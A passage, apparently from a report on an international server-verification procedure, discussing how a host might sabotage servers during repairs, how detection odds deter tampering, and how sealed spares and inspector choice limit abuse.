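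Making repairs less useful to the host matters more than identifying every deliberate breakdown. Cankaya adopts a rule from cryptography that cheating is deterred when the chance of detection times the penalty for getting caught exceeds the expected gain. Suppose the joint procedure has a 10% chance of exposing tampering at each repair. A host that needed five repairs to complete an attack would have a 41% chance of being caught (1 − 0.9⁵). If one repair were enough, the chance would be only 10%, so the procedure has to prevent the host from completing an attack in a single repair, for example by keeping the server off while it is open.

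Sealed spare servers remove most of the host's remaining incentive to break a server. When one breaks, the test moves to a spare, and nobody opens the broken machine until the test is over. The host could destroy the spares too, but that would only stop the test, which it could already do by opening a circuit breaker.

The visiting party might also cause breakdowns to get its inspector into the host's building, since the inspector attends each repair. Its sensors connect to the servers' supply, and a badly or maliciously designed sensor could damage the servers. The host should therefore be able to choose which approved inspector attends, and to ask for a joint examination of the sensors whenever a server fails near one.
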